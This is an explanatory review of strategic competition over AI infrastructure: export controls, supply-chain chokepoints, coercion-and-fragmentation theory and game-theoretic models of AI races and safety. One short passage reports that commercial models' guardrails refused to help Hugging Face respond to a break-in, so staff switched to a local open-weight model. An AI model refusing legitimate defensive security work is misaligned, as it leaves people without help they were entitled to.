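# Strategic competition over AI infrastructure and dependency: its effects on innovation, fragmentation and shared safeguards

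## What states are competing over

Artificial intelligence depends on electricity, large data centres, specialised chips and the machines that make them, and a few countries supply most of these. In recent years, the United States and China have each restricted what the other may buy. Other governments, most of which rely on foreign companies for much of what an AI service needs, have begun to ask what they would do if a supplier stopped serving them. Analysts disagree about how this rivalry affects the pace of innovation, the unity of the world's technology systems, and the safety rules that rivals might share.

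*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, splits the "race" into two contests. The United States and China compete to have the best models and the most computing power, and Späth thinks whoever comes first gains a great deal. Every other state can get AI good enough for its purposes without building the best model. Its real choice is which foreign suppliers to rely on and on what terms, which Späth calls "managed dependency".

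### The AI stack

The AI stack consists of the layers that an AI service needs: energy, chips and chipmaking tools, data centres and cloud services, models, and applications. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a survey of who supplies what by the research firm Rhodium Group, also includes raw materials, telecom networks and devices such as robots.

The usual problem in powering data centres is building enough power plants and lines. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough electricity by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than double the projected American figure. This advantage shrinks if the data centres use Chinese chips, because Huawei's flagship server system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power. The 280 gigawatts would then provide only as much computing power as about 110 gigawatts of data centres with American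 hardware.

China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals and accounts for about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the glass cores of fibre-optic cable. The germanium market is tiny, but a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary rack. Rhodium Group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a new rare-earth mine outside China takes roughly eight years to open.

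States are competing mostly over chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia designs the chips that make up most of the world's AI compute (the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run models). Nvidia does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes 92% of the most advanced chips, according to a 2021 estimate cited by Späth. Samsung, in South Korea, makes most of the rest. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. Two South Korean firms sell about 85% of that memory, and the American firm Micron sells the rest.

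ASML, one level further down, is a Dutch company that sells almost all of the world's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its *Strategic report* for 2025 lists 5,100 suppliers and an order backlog of €38.8 billion, more than its sales for that year. A competitor would therefore have to reproduce a network of suppliers as well as a machine. China is trying to do so, and Späth describes a laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers copied the company's most advanced type of machine, though as of June 2026 it was unclear whether the copy fully worked. Chip plants that own a machine still rely on its maker for spare parts and servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allied countries to withhold both from Chinese plants.

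Few organisations own AI chips in quantity. Most rent time on them from cloud companies, and even OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the AI compute they use. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, 4% (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5%.

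A customer unhappy with Amazon can move to Google with some difficulty, but both companies answer to the same government. The difficulty of moving also depends on the type of computing work. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates batch jobs, such as data analysis that can wait, as highly portable. Answering users' requests is less portable because the servers should be near the users. Training a large model is hardly portable at all because thousands of chips must work in sync at a site with enough power and cooling.

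Models are the easiest layer to swap. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Rhodium Group finds that US companies have built every model that advanced the frontier since 2023, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind. But many firms already run several models side by side, and changing model supplier is far easier than replacing hardware. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot take back copies that users already have.

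Applications come last. Local companies often write them, but a product with a domestic name may still send every request to a model hosted abroad.

### Dependency, chokepoints and export controls

Dependency here means reliance on a foreign supplier that the user could not replace quickly or cheaply if access ended. Market share is a poor guide to it. A country that buys all its AI models abroad, from competing sellers under different governments, may be less dependent than one that imports a little germanium from the only large producer.

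A chokepoint is a layer or component with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny it to others. Lithography machines and refined rare earths are both examples. A government other than the supplier's own can have this control. ASML's machines contain American components, and Späth recounts how the US government used that fact to press the Netherlands not to license sales to China.

The usual instrument is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence before a product, technology or service may go to foreign users. The government can grant, delay or refuse the licence, or attach conditions to it. Some controls also apply to sales outside the country that imposes them. In October 2025, China announced that it would require a licence for sales between two other countries of magnets containing as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium (two rare earths). A US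 rule of November 2026 covers remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over a network without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already abroad if a data centre starts selling large amounts of computing on them to Chinese companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round earlier restrictions.

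### A hospital without a domestic supplier

In a country with no AI developer, a hospital's doctors might dictate notes into a local company's application that drafts discharge letters and flags urgent cases. The application would send each request to an American model on an American cloud, while patient records would stay on the hospital's premises, as national law requires.

Users could lose access to a model because its developer retires it or obeys an order from its government. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for all users days after its launch, when someone found a way around the model's safeguards and the US then imposed export controls. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), a legal analysis, dates the order to 12 June 2026 and the return of access to 1 July. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 to write its letters would have lost it for nineteen days,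 for reasons unrelated to the hospital.

Commercial models can also be unavailable for a particular task. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected a break-in, it asked commercial models for help, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the request. Its staff then ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines.

The cloud provider is another point of failure. It can close the account over a payment dispute or under sanctions, leaving nowhere to run the model even if the model itself is still available. Restrictions on chips take longer to have an effect. If a government refuses a licence for new chips, the old ones keep working, and the hospital notices only when capacity runs short. Problems with updates emerge even more slowly. Singh and Sengupta (2025) warn in *Sovereign AI* that repeated updates can shift a model's behaviour away from what its users intended,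 unless they have the means to monitor and retest it.

Keeping the records at home does not help with any of this. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the ability to run the system. The hospital owns its data but lacks operational sovereignty because it cannot run its service.

The hospital could buy a server and install an open-weight model, so that it no longer depended on the developer or the cloud provider. It would still rely on foreign chips that will age, and it would have to test the new model before any doctor relied on it. It could then lose its AI over years rather than overnight, which is a large improvement but still some way from independence. Governments make the same trade-off on a larger scale through sovereign AI, a state's effort to control some or all of the stack it relies on. Singh and Sengupta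 treat such control as a matter of degree, and Späth thinks virtually no state can control every layer.

### What would count as evidence

Fragmentation is the division of a shared technology system, and writers use the word for three different things.

Supply chains divide when buyers on each side stop purchasing from the other. The foreign share of purchases at each layer of the supply chain measures how far this has gone. For example, foreign companies still hold about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking tools, but Rhodium Group calculates that the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China have shrunk by about 3% a year since mid-2024, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36% a year.

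Technical systems divide when products from one side no longer work with products from the other. Researchers could measure this division by the engineering time needed to move a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, or by which standards countries adopt. For example, the United States has opened the whole 6 GHz radio band to Wi-Fi, while Brazil, India and several EU countries have signalled that they will follow China and give the upper part to mobile networks.

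Rules are fragmented when a company cannot satisfy two governments at once, or must do the same compliance work twice to satisfy both. Counting conflicting or duplicate obligations would show how fragmented the rules are.

These can move separately. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, routes its engineers to Chinese open-weight models by default, while Washington and Beijing are tightening their rules against each other.

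Innovation can be measured in several ways. Research spending and patents measure effort, capability scores such as Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks measure results, and the compute a developer needs to reach a given score measures efficiency. The effect of a restriction also depends on whose innovation is measured, because one restriction can slow the country it targets, push that country to invent substitutes, and cut the revenue that the seller would have spent on research. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reportedly gained about 25% in training efficiency on its Kimi K3 model from a technique that added under 2% to the compute. Counting inventions cannot show whether chip scarcity led to this one, because Moonshot might also have developed it with plenty of chips.

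Safe development is harder to measure because success is largely the absence of accidents. Researchers can track how long developers test a model before release, what share of staff and compute they give to safety, whether outsiders may test the model and publish their findings, and how quickly developers fix known faults. Shared safeguards are safety rules, tests, warnings or limits that rival states or companies all follow. Researchers can assess these by looking at which rivals take part, whether the text binds them, and whether anyone can check compliance, since a signature without a means of checking is weak evidence of restraint.

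### Chronology

- October 2022: The United States begins to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- 2023: China restricts exports of gallium and germanium.
- January 2025: The US issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- May 2025: The US announces that it will not enforce that rule.
- October 2025: China announces its licence rule for magnets.
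- November 2025: China postpones the magnet rule for a year in a trade truce.
- June 2026: US export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models until 1 July.
- September 2026: Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- 19 November 2026: The US remote-access rule takes effect. Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
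- 20 November 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two agreed that humans should stay involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The two positions

People who welcome the competition argue that fear of dependence persuades governments and companies to pay for mines, chip plants and models that nobody would have funded while the cheapest supplier seemed reliable. They also argue that a world with several suppliers is harder to coerce and does not stall when one of them fails. On safety, they say that a developer well ahead of a careless rival has time to hold a model back and test it, and that the leading country has more say over the rules that others adopt. Slowing down alone, in their view, would leave those decisions to whoever cares least about safety. Some supporters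 add that common regulation has its own drawbacks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

People who fear the competition doubt that anyone would use a lead to work on safety. If coming second is very damaging, each side has reason to skip testing that would give its rival time to catch up, even when both would prefer that neither skipped it. Common rules also depend on engineers talking to each other, prompt warnings about faults, and some means of inspection. These critics worry that rivalry cuts off all three, because information that helps the other side avoid an accident may also help it catch up. They also argue that building duplicate supply chains means paying twice for the same discoveries.

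Rhodium Group's account offers some support to each camp. Models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own have nudged Washington and Beijing towards a common approach to releasing such systems, but have also strengthened American calls for tighter controls on China. Much therefore depends on whether fear of a shared danger can keep the two governments talking while they deny each other chips and minerals, and on what leaders actually do with a lead.

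No single kind of evidence settles this question. Theory can show which assumptions a conclusion needs, but not whether they hold. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually with small stakes and participants who do not run governments or AI companies. Natural experiments, in which a real restriction affects some firms but not similar ones, give the best estimates of what a policy did to sales or patents, but provide little evidence about safety. Measurements of compute and models describe the present with known gaps. For example, Epoch AI's figure for China excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Case histories show that something can happen and how, but not how often.

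## Economic theory: how dependence gives power and why resisting it divides markets

Trade usually benefits both sides, but stopping it can hurt one side much more than the other. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described how a powerful state could exploit this. It would build up trade with partners who could not easily buy or sell elsewhere, and the mere possibility of a stoppage would make them more compliant. Hirschman was writing about Nazi Germany, which had recently used trade to make central Europe serve its war machine, as the political economist Frieden (2026) recalls in *Comment*. Hardly anyone cited the book at the time, according to Eichengreen in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but economists have since returned to it.

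Hirschman advised small countries to avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power. He devised an index of this risk that adds up the squares of the partners' shares of a country's trade. A country that buys 90% of its imports from one partner and 10% from another scores 0.82, and one that buys half from each scores 0.50.

The index covers pairs of countries, but payments and data travel through networks, and two countries may both depend on a hub that belongs to neither.

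### Watching and cutting off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call the power that comes from such hubs "weaponized interdependence". *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

Farrell and Newman think global networks become more lopsided over time, whereas earlier scholars had expected them to become less so. Newcomers tend to join whichever service already has the most users, because a larger service is more useful and its operator learns faster. A few hubs end up with most of the traffic, although nobody planned it for political reasons. A challenger then needs both a better product and a way to get many users to move at once.

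SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew this way. In the early 1970s, the New York bank that later became Citibank was developing its own messaging system, and its European and American competitors worried about depending on it. They founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. The banks had avoided depending on one company, but the hub they built was one that governments could later use against other countries.

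A state can use a hub to read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that let it act. In finance, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could get information from American companies but, as of 2019, had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

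AI has similar hubs. A cloud company knows who rents its chips, and a developer that hosts its own model receives every request. The American government has also acquired legal means of cutting users off, including the remote-access rule and the precedent its June order to Anthropic set for models. A foreign government has little chance to monitor or cut off a user who runs an open-weight model on their own server.

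### Why countries leave a system that benefits them

Countries that see this power will try to protect themselves from it. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models what happens when they do. Its main example is a global payment system controlled by one dominant power, the hegemon. Governments move first, by taxing or subsidising their own firms' use of the global system and of a domestic alternative. The hegemon then threatens to cut off each foreign firm's access unless the firm pays or changes its behaviour in some way. Firms accept or refuse, and produce with whatever inputs they still have.

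A firm accepts if

V − T ≥ V₀

where V is its profit with access, T is the cost of meeting the hegemon's demands, and V₀ is its profit without access. The most that the hegemon can demand is therefore V − V₀, and this gap is its power over the firm. Economies of scale widen the gap from both ends. Each new user makes the global system more productive, which raises V. Each user who neglects the domestic alternative makes that less productive, which lowers V₀.

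The hegemon's interests partly match the world's. It wants more firms to join the global system, because that makes the system more valuable and lets the hegemon demand more. But it also gains when other countries' domestic alternatives weaken, so it pushes firms to use them less than would be efficient. For the same reason, it may subsidise its exports so that foreign industries never reach a competitive size, whereas in textbook theory a country with market power should charge foreigners more. Some Americans who favour selling chips to China similarly argue that the sales would keep Chinese buyers dependent.

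Foreign governments expect the hegemon to take the whole gap, leaving their countries with only V₀, so each government does best by making V₀ as large as possible. It can do so through anti-coercion policy, meaning measures taken in advance to reduce the harm a foreign power could do by cutting the country off. In the basic model, the best policy is to subsidise the domestic system and ban the global one. Every country does this, so the hegemon loses all its power. Clayton and colleagues present the total ban as an extreme case. In their general model, countries still tend to move away from the hegemon but need not cut every tie.

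Some of the waste would occur even without coercion. Let ξ measure how much one country's use of the global system helps the others. A planner acting for the whole world would subsidise the system by ξ/(1 + ξ) of its price, which is 20% if ξ is 0.25. Governments acting separately, with no hegemon to fear, would offer no subsidy because nearly all the benefit would go abroad. If they feared coercion, they would ban the system.

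As an invented example, suppose ten countries share a cloud system, and each gets one point of value for every country that uses it. That gives each country 10 points and the group 100. Their domestic systems, which hardly anyone uses, would be worth 6 points each. The supplier's government can therefore demand 4 points from each country, leaving each with 6. A country can raise its domestic system's value to 7 by moving its firms there in advance, so it leaves. When all ten have left, they have 70 points between them and the supplier has nothing.

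No government in this example made a mistake. Each considered how leaving would help its own firms and ignored the one-point loss that its departure caused for every country still on the system.

Companies take even less account of the wider effects of their choices than governments do. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, discuss Huawei's network technology, assuming that it becomes more useful to each firm as others adopt it. If the United States presses firms one at a time to drop it, each firm weighs only its own loss, and each departure gives the others less reason to keep the technology. A government would consider the harm to all its firms and resist more. But pressing a government also has an advantage for the hegemon, because it can threaten one industry to get a concession in another. To stop sales of chipmaking tools to China, for example,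 the United States could threaten either ASML or the Dutch government.

### Why a dominant power might tie its own hands

The supplier in the cloud example asked for 4 points from each country and got none. Suppose it had instead bound itself to take no more than a fifth of the system's value. Each country would keep 8 points, one more than it could get at home, so all ten would stay and the supplier would collect 20. Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this result for their basic model. A hegemon that commits to taking a small enough share does better than one that makes no commitment, and the other countries also gain. On this view, bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can preserve a dominant country's power by limiting how it may use it.

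The bargain can still collapse. If two countries leave the cloud system for unrelated reasons, it is worth only 8 points to each of the rest. They keep 6.4 after the supplier takes its fifth, and would be better off at home. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024), an earlier version of the theory, calls this process a "fragmentation doom loop". Its example is Russia, which developed its own bank-messaging system after the sanctions of 2014. China has also built a payment system, partly to offer other countries an alternative. Both were inefficient substitutes for the global system when the paper appeared.

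A promise of restraint works only if others believe it, and the theory assumes that the hegemon can bind itself. In AI, a binding commitment might be a treaty that limits when the US government may order a company to cut off foreign customers. An ordinary regulation would probably not reassure anyone, since the United States withdrew its worldwide licensing rule for chips within months of issuing it.

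### What a second supplier is worth

The hegemon's power does not rise in proportion to its market share. Clayton and colleagues assume a constant elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how readily buyers switch between foreign suppliers. At s = 3, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price cuts the relative quantity that buyers take from it by about 3%. If a supplier with share w of a country's spending on imports of some input cuts the country off, the cost of those imports is multiplied by

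(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

This matches the expression in the paper, where w is a share of imports and excludes domestic purchases. At s = 3, the expression simplifies to one divided by the square root of the remaining share.

| Dominant supplier's share of imports | Cost of imports multiplied by | Profits lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | 5% |
| 80% | 2.24 | 12% |
| 90% | 3.16 | 16% |
| 95% | 4.47 | 20% |

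The last column applies the paper's fuller formula, which also lets firms switch to domestic suppliers. It assumes that firms spend 5% of their input budget on this input and buy 80% of it abroad. The elasticity between domestic and foreign supplies is 1.5, half the elasticity between foreign suppliers, and the returns-to-scale parameter is 0.8, as in the paper. All the figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates for AI.

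Diversifying helps most when one supplier is close to a monopoly. Reducing its share from 95% to 85% lowers the cost multiplier from 4.47 to 2.58, while reducing it from 50% to 40% lowers the multiplier only from 1.41 to 1.29. Hirschman's index is much less sensitive to changes near monopoly. If a country with two suppliers goes from 90% reliance on one to 95%, the index rises by about a tenth while the cost multiplier rises by 41%.

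A country can also reduce its exposure by producing more at home, but this takes a larger shift. If one foreign supplier provides 90% of its imports of an input, moving a tenth of all imports to another foreign source cuts the potential loss of profits from about 16% to 12%. This shifts 8% of the country's total spending on the input. To get the same protection by cutting imports from every supplier proportionally, the country would have to raise domestic production from 20% to 40% of that spending.

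Clayton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about finance, where the United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of a country's imports. They argue that if China supplied even 10% of the world's financial services, a small or medium-sized economy could withstand much of the pressure from the American bloc. China would have little power over that economy in turn, because at s = 3, losing a supplier with a 10% share raises import costs by only about 5%. Governments could therefore gain a lot of security by diversifying at only a few chokepoints.

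### How well the theory fits chips, cloud and models

The published estimates use 2019 data and divide the economy into finance and everything else. In these estimates, finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. AI chips are not measured separately, and Clayton and colleagues note that averaging across such a broad category may also hide Chinese control of rare earths.

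They use an elasticity of 6 for goods and other services and 1.78 for finance. If a supplier with a 90% share cuts a country off, import costs rise by a factor of 1.6 at an elasticity of 6 and about 19 at 1.78. Their main estimates include no separate elasticity for any layer of the AI stack, so applying the theory to AI requires judging which layers are more like finance.

Chips seem to fit the theory well because plants are expensive, experience matters a great deal, and buyers have few alternatives. But the American government does not control the whole supply chain. Clayton and colleagues estimate power separately for the United States alone and for a bloc that includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The bloc's power over chips is close to total if its members act together. The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more at the same price. This is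 doubtful in chipmaking, where ASML alone has a backlog worth more than a year's sales. A cut-off could therefore do more damage than the formula implies, though the damage would come later because chips already in use keep running.

Cloud services also have economies of scale, but a cloud customer gains less from other customers than a bank gains from other banks using SWIFT. One country's departure would therefore harm the rest less, and the doom loop would be weaker. Amazon, Microsoft and Google count as one supplier for the purposes of coercion, since they answer to the same government.

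AI models fit the theory worst because they are the easiest layer to swap, which suggests a high elasticity of substitution. A hegemon would gain more power from models if customers built so much of their software around one country's models that switching became expensive.

The theory simplifies by assuming a single hegemon, whereas both the United States and China supply AI. A third country might use an offer from one to resist the other, or both might demand that it choose between them. Clayton and colleagues leave competition between hegemons to future work.

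The model also leaves out research. Its technologies improve with use, but nobody invents new ones, so building a second system adds security and reduces scale. Dividing the market is less wasteful than the theory implies if separate teams find different solutions, or if one system keeps running when another fails. The model's conclusion that fragmentation is wasteful is therefore weak evidence about the pace of innovation.

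### Politics inside the countries

Frieden's comment responds to a companion survey by the same three economists, but most of it also applies to the fragmentation theory. He accepts that power comes from the gap between having access and losing it, but he has doubts about the governments that do the bargaining.

One problem with the theory is its assumption that each foreign firm is so small that the hegemon loses nothing by cutting it off. Real export controls close profitable markets, and Frieden points out that the goods a target most needs may also be the ones that exporters most want to sell. The target will believe the threat only if the sender's government can withstand complaints from its own companies. This objection is serious for advanced chips because their largest buyers are not small firms.

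Nobody knows how much a government would sacrifice for a geopolitical gain. Frieden thinks researchers cannot infer this from a government's behaviour, because governments act strategically. The general version of the fragmentation theory accounts for political aims by adding a term for them to each country's welfare, but someone would still have to decide how large that term is.

Domestic politics also determines whether pressure works. If a country's army is blocking a concession, sanctions that leave the army untouched may achieve nothing. Countries under pressure can develop substitutes. Frieden mentions that Nazi Germany invented polyurethane to replace rubber, which a model with a fixed elasticity would not have predicted.

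His account of networks supports the doom loop and gives it a political mechanism. Companies that join a foreign network profit from it, gain influence at home and press their government to stay. When the network shrinks, those companies lose influence and leaving becomes easier. On this account, a firm whose products run on an American cloud would lobby to keep access to it.

### A map of an AI arms race

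Economic theory of this kind explains little about electricity shortages or attacks on data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes both in a causal-loop diagram, which uses arrows to show how a change in one quantity affects another. The diagram covers chips, power, water, data and skilled workers, first within one country and then between rivals.

Growth in AI creates shortages of these inputs, and the shortages prompt investment that permits more growth. Because a power plant takes longer to build than a shipment of chips takes to arrive, a country can have plenty of one input and still be held back by a shortage of another. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, starting fast and levelling off as inputs run short, with foreign supplies postponing the slowdown.

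The rivalry adds another loop. When one country's AI power grows, its rival feels threatened and invests more, and the first country responds. Each can also attack the other's inputs to hold it back. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's drone strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. The strikes show that data centres can be military targets, but not that the rest of the loop works as drawn.

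Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that this will lead to strategic competition. The diagram shows what could follow from these assumptions but cannot confirm them. It also leaves out improvements in training efficiency, which could loosen the limits on growth.

Arrows alone also cannot show whether a race will speed up or fade, because both kinds of race have the same diagram. Suppose one country adds 10 units of compute and each side then responds to the other's latest addition by building half as much. The additions run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the two countries together never add more than 20. If each side instead builds 10% more than its rival just did, the additions grow until a resource runs out. Clancy and Naugle call their model preliminary and plan a numerical simulation, which would need evidence of how strongly governments react to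 each other.

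## Models of races: when competition reduces safety and when it does not

Game theorists study races by specifying what each competitor wants and can do, then looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor would gain by changing only its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind for AI, which later authors still extend or dispute.

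Several teams want to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The team with the highest performance builds the AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose one team has a capability of 1.0 and its only rival has 0.7. A rival that takes no safety precautions performs at 0.7, so the leader can choose a safety level just under 0.3 and still win. The chance of disaster is then a little over 70%. If the rival's capability were 0.4, the larger lead would allow a safety level of almost 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to a little over 40%.

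Hostility shrinks this budget. Let each team value its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. In the example with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.7, the rival can win only by setting its safety 0.3 below the leader's. That is worth about s − 0.3 to the rival, while standing aside is worth s(1 − e). It stands aside as long as

s ≤ 0.3/e

With complete enmity (e = 1), losing is as bad as a disaster, and the leader's safety level is back to 0.3. If e is 0.5, the leader can raise it to 0.6. Halving the enmity therefore makes the race as safe as doubling the lead would.

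Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can also increase the danger, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when more teams compete. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

### Can a country buy safety with its lead?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. It proposes that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when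 models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if spent on making AI do what its developers intend.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply to Amodei, summarises his view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei therefore wants to protect that lead. His essay asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

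Armstrong's model supports Amodei only because it makes two strong assumptions, that even the smallest advantage decides the race and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, relaxes both. In its model, luck affects who wins, and the overall risk depends on a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's safety. Laggards tend to cut more corners than capable leaders, so for plausible weights, the race becomes more dangerous as the weight on the loser's safety increases. Each side also has a reason to leave safety spending to the other.

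In an invented example, export controls slow the follower, and the wider lead allows the leader to raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.5. The follower tries to catch up by cutting its own safety from 0.3 to zero. If both count equally, overall safety falls from 0.3 to 0.25, so the controls make the race slightly more dangerous.

A follower might also give up, which would make the race safer. Emery and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Relations between Washington and Beijing look more like the high-enmity case, which counts against Amodei's argument. However, a careless system months behind the frontier may do less damage than a careless one at the frontier, and a fixed weight on the loser's safety does not reflect that difference.

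None of these models includes the possibility that the trailing country will try to stop the leader. Bauschard worries that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a lasting advantage, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while it still could.

Armstrong's model treats capabilities as fixed, so the leader can give up some of its advantage for safety without first having raced to gain it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that a company at the front has more influence over its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. How much of a lead safety would use up is also disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that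 is right, the United States could adopt those rules without needing a larger lead, though a long pause would be a different matter.

### More rivals, same resources

More competitors can make an industry less safe even if its total resources stay the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as capable people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

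A stripped-down race, much simpler than theirs, shows why. Let a firm's chance of winning equal its share of all the spending on speed, and let the chance that its AI is safe equal the fraction of its own budget that it spends on safety. Each firm maximises the product of the two. With n equal firms, each ends up spending this fraction of its budget on speed:

(n − 1)/(2n − 1)

That is 33% for two firms, 40% for three and 47% for ten. The firms' combined budget is the same in every case. But with more rivals, each firm has a smaller share of the speed spending, so a little more effort raises its odds of winning by a larger proportion.

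Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size; above it, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes that AGI more or less dangerous depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. This complicates the case for chip restrictions as a safety measure, because reducing every firm's compute would slow the race but might not make the outcome safer. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each improve outcomes in some environments.

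These results concern firms. Applied to countries, they suggest that each new national programme adds to the danger if it draws on the same limited supply of chips and researchers. A programme that only adapts existing models for local hospitals or tax offices is not competing to reach AGI first, so the model barely applies to it.

### Firms that hold back without being told to

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

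A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and the first effect is stronger. If α and β measure the two effects, then profits grow at a rate of α − β when both firms race, and at g(α − β) when both keep to the pace of safety. Starting level with each other and with safety, they do at least as well by pacing together if the hazard of racing, λ, satisfies

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

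Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and safety research moves at 60% of racing speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, their profits grow by 6% a year, so they do better by slowing down if racing carries more than about a 4% annual risk of disaster. Whether they hold back also depends on what either could gain by pulling ahead alone.

Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and lasting joint restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only restraint is when the hazard is high. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm does what it expects its rival to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour restraint, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

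In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium of restraint, the leader gets no lasting reward. When one firm is ahead, it stops at a chosen distance above safety while the follower races to catch up. The follower's race adds no risk because only the more capable firm's position matters for safety. A company might accept losing its lead this way, but a government that regards its lead as a matter of national security probably would not. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the players in their model care only about profits.

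Secrecy weakens rival firms' incentive to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose latest capabilities stay hidden until deployment. A firm that exceeds the shared pace can then build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. The temptation grows with the time between building a model and deploying it.

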